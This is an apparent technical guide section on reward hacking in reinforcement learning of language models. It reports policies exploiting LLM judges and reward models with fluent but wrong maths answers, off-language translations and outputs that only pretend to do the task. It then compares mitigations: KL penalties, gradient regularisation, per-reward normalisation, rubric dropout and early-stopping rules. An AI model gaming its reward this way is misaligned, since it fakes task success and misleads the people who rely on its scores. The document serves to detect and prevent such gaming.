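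The wrong solutions were fluent. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. A monitor that checks only for gibberish would miss this kind of error. The equivalent in writing might be a well-phrased explanation with one false step.

A judge's general accuracy can't replace an audit. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with a version further trained to check answers. The trained version was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, compared with only one for the original. Wang's judges had no such training, so the link between accuracy and resistance to exploitation may not hold for fine-tuned judges.

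### Penalising change and steep rewards

A KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting model, can prevent a collapse. However, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that it penalises every change equally, whether or not the grader judges that change reliably. It therefore slows useful learning too. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), strengthening the penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In Liu and colleagues' study, the penalty didn't prevent reward hacking at all.

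Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose penalising something else. They argue that exploits often depend on narrow peaks in the reward, where a small change to the policy would lose much of the score. Training then maximises

average reward − γ × (length of the reward's gradient)²

The gradient measures how steeply the reward changes as the policy's parameters change. The penalty steers training towards flatter regions, and γ sets its strength. In practice, the program computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference to correct the update.

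The first two columns of the table give each method's accuracy on school maths problems after training with a small LLM judge. The last column gives the policy's win rate against reference answers to general instructions, after training with a reward model.

| Training | Maths, 0.5B policy | Maths, 1.5B policy | Instructions, 3B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% | 44.2% |
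| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 59.2% |

Without a penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. Gradient regularisation did best in every column, although GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the instruction test. In another maths experiment, the method lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but the total time rose by only about 1% because generating the rollouts took 7.4 seconds. Tuning γ takes additional runs.

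A rising gradient norm can also be a sign of hacking, since the norm grew when hacking began in the run without a penalty. But Ackermann and colleagues caution that the method could favour a wrong answer if the reward around it is flat. A judge that overrates all long answers might create such a flat region, where the penalty would offer little protection and the gradient norm would not reveal the problem.

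### Normalising several rewards separately

To keep the most variable of several rewards from dominating their sum, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, subtract the mean of each reward and divide by its standard deviation before adding them:

Aᵢ = Σₖ (rₖᵢ − mean(rₖ)) / std(rₖ)

Here rₖᵢ is reward k's score for rollout i. Two unrelated rewards then each have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, whatever their original scales.

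In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Text that wasn't in Chinese at all could still score high on readability. After ordinary GRPO, 68.7% of the model's translations were not in Chinese, up from 14.7% before training. When each reward was normalised separately, the figure was 5.6%.

Fixing the reward worked almost as well as separate normalisation. After Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for text in the wrong language, only 1.2% of the GRPO policy's translations were not in Chinese. GPT-4o-mini preferred that policy's translations to the original model's 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the policy trained with separate normalisation. A known fault in the reward is therefore worth fixing even when the training method can limit the damage.

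Separate normalisation needs no extra judge calls, but it gives every reward equal influence, including one whose differences are mostly noise. In the earlier example of exam explanations, it would raise ROUGE-L's correlation with the total reward from 0.04 to 0.71, even if the small differences in ROUGE-L had nothing to do with quality. Conflicting rewards can also cancel each other out. When Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that favoured long answers with a reward for matching the reference's length, the policy's scores on both hardly changed from their starting values.

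### Changing the rubric or stopping early

Yang and colleagues tried to make a rubric harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of its criteria at each training step. They scored all rollouts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. The method needs no additional judge calls. Dropping about half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's average held-out score in steps 400–600 from 50.4 to 57.4 in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine.

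The policy still declined after its peak, losing 16.4 points in science instead of 21.5. The ordinary run's best checkpoint scored 67.5, far better than the average late checkpoint from the modified run, so keeping it would have helped more than changing the rubric and training to the end.

Early stopping requires saved checkpoints and regular evaluation. It can also end a run during a temporary dip, and random variation in the held-out score makes such dips likely. Suppose the held-out judge scores responses to the same 200 prompts from 0 to 1 at every check, and the change for each prompt has a standard deviation of 0.3. The margin of error for the average change is then 1.96 × 0.3/√200, or about 0.04. In the science run, the score fell by about one point out of 100 per check, so a steady decline would have taken roughly four checks, or 80 steps, to reach that margin. Stopping then would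 have been late, but much better than continuing for 400 steps.

### Stopping rules

The following rules put these results into practice. The thresholds are reasonable starting points, not values that an experiment has shown to be best.

1. Don't start if the policy already writes a flaw that the grader scores above its ordinary rollouts. Fix the grader or the references, then repeat the audit.
2. Pause if the held-out score has fallen from its best value by more than the margin of error, stays there for two checks, and the training reward is still rising. Return to the best checkpoint.
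3. Pause immediately if readers find several texts that refuse, ignore or only pretend to do the task, whatever the judges' scores.
4. If length, copying or repetition has changed by half since the start, have people compare 100 pairs of answers from the current and an earlier checkpoint without knowing which is which. Go back if they prefer the earlier one in 60 or more.
5. If a flaw is spreading but held-out quality is still rising, save the checkpoint and check more often. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, judge hacking passed the study's lower threshold before the accuracy of the training rollouts peaked.
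6. Stop at a step limit set in advance, even if no warning has appeared. Extending the run requires a new audit of the current policy.
7. Test the chosen checkpoint on new prompts before using it. The highest of 30 noisy scores is partly luck, so the score that selected the checkpoint will usually overstate its quality.
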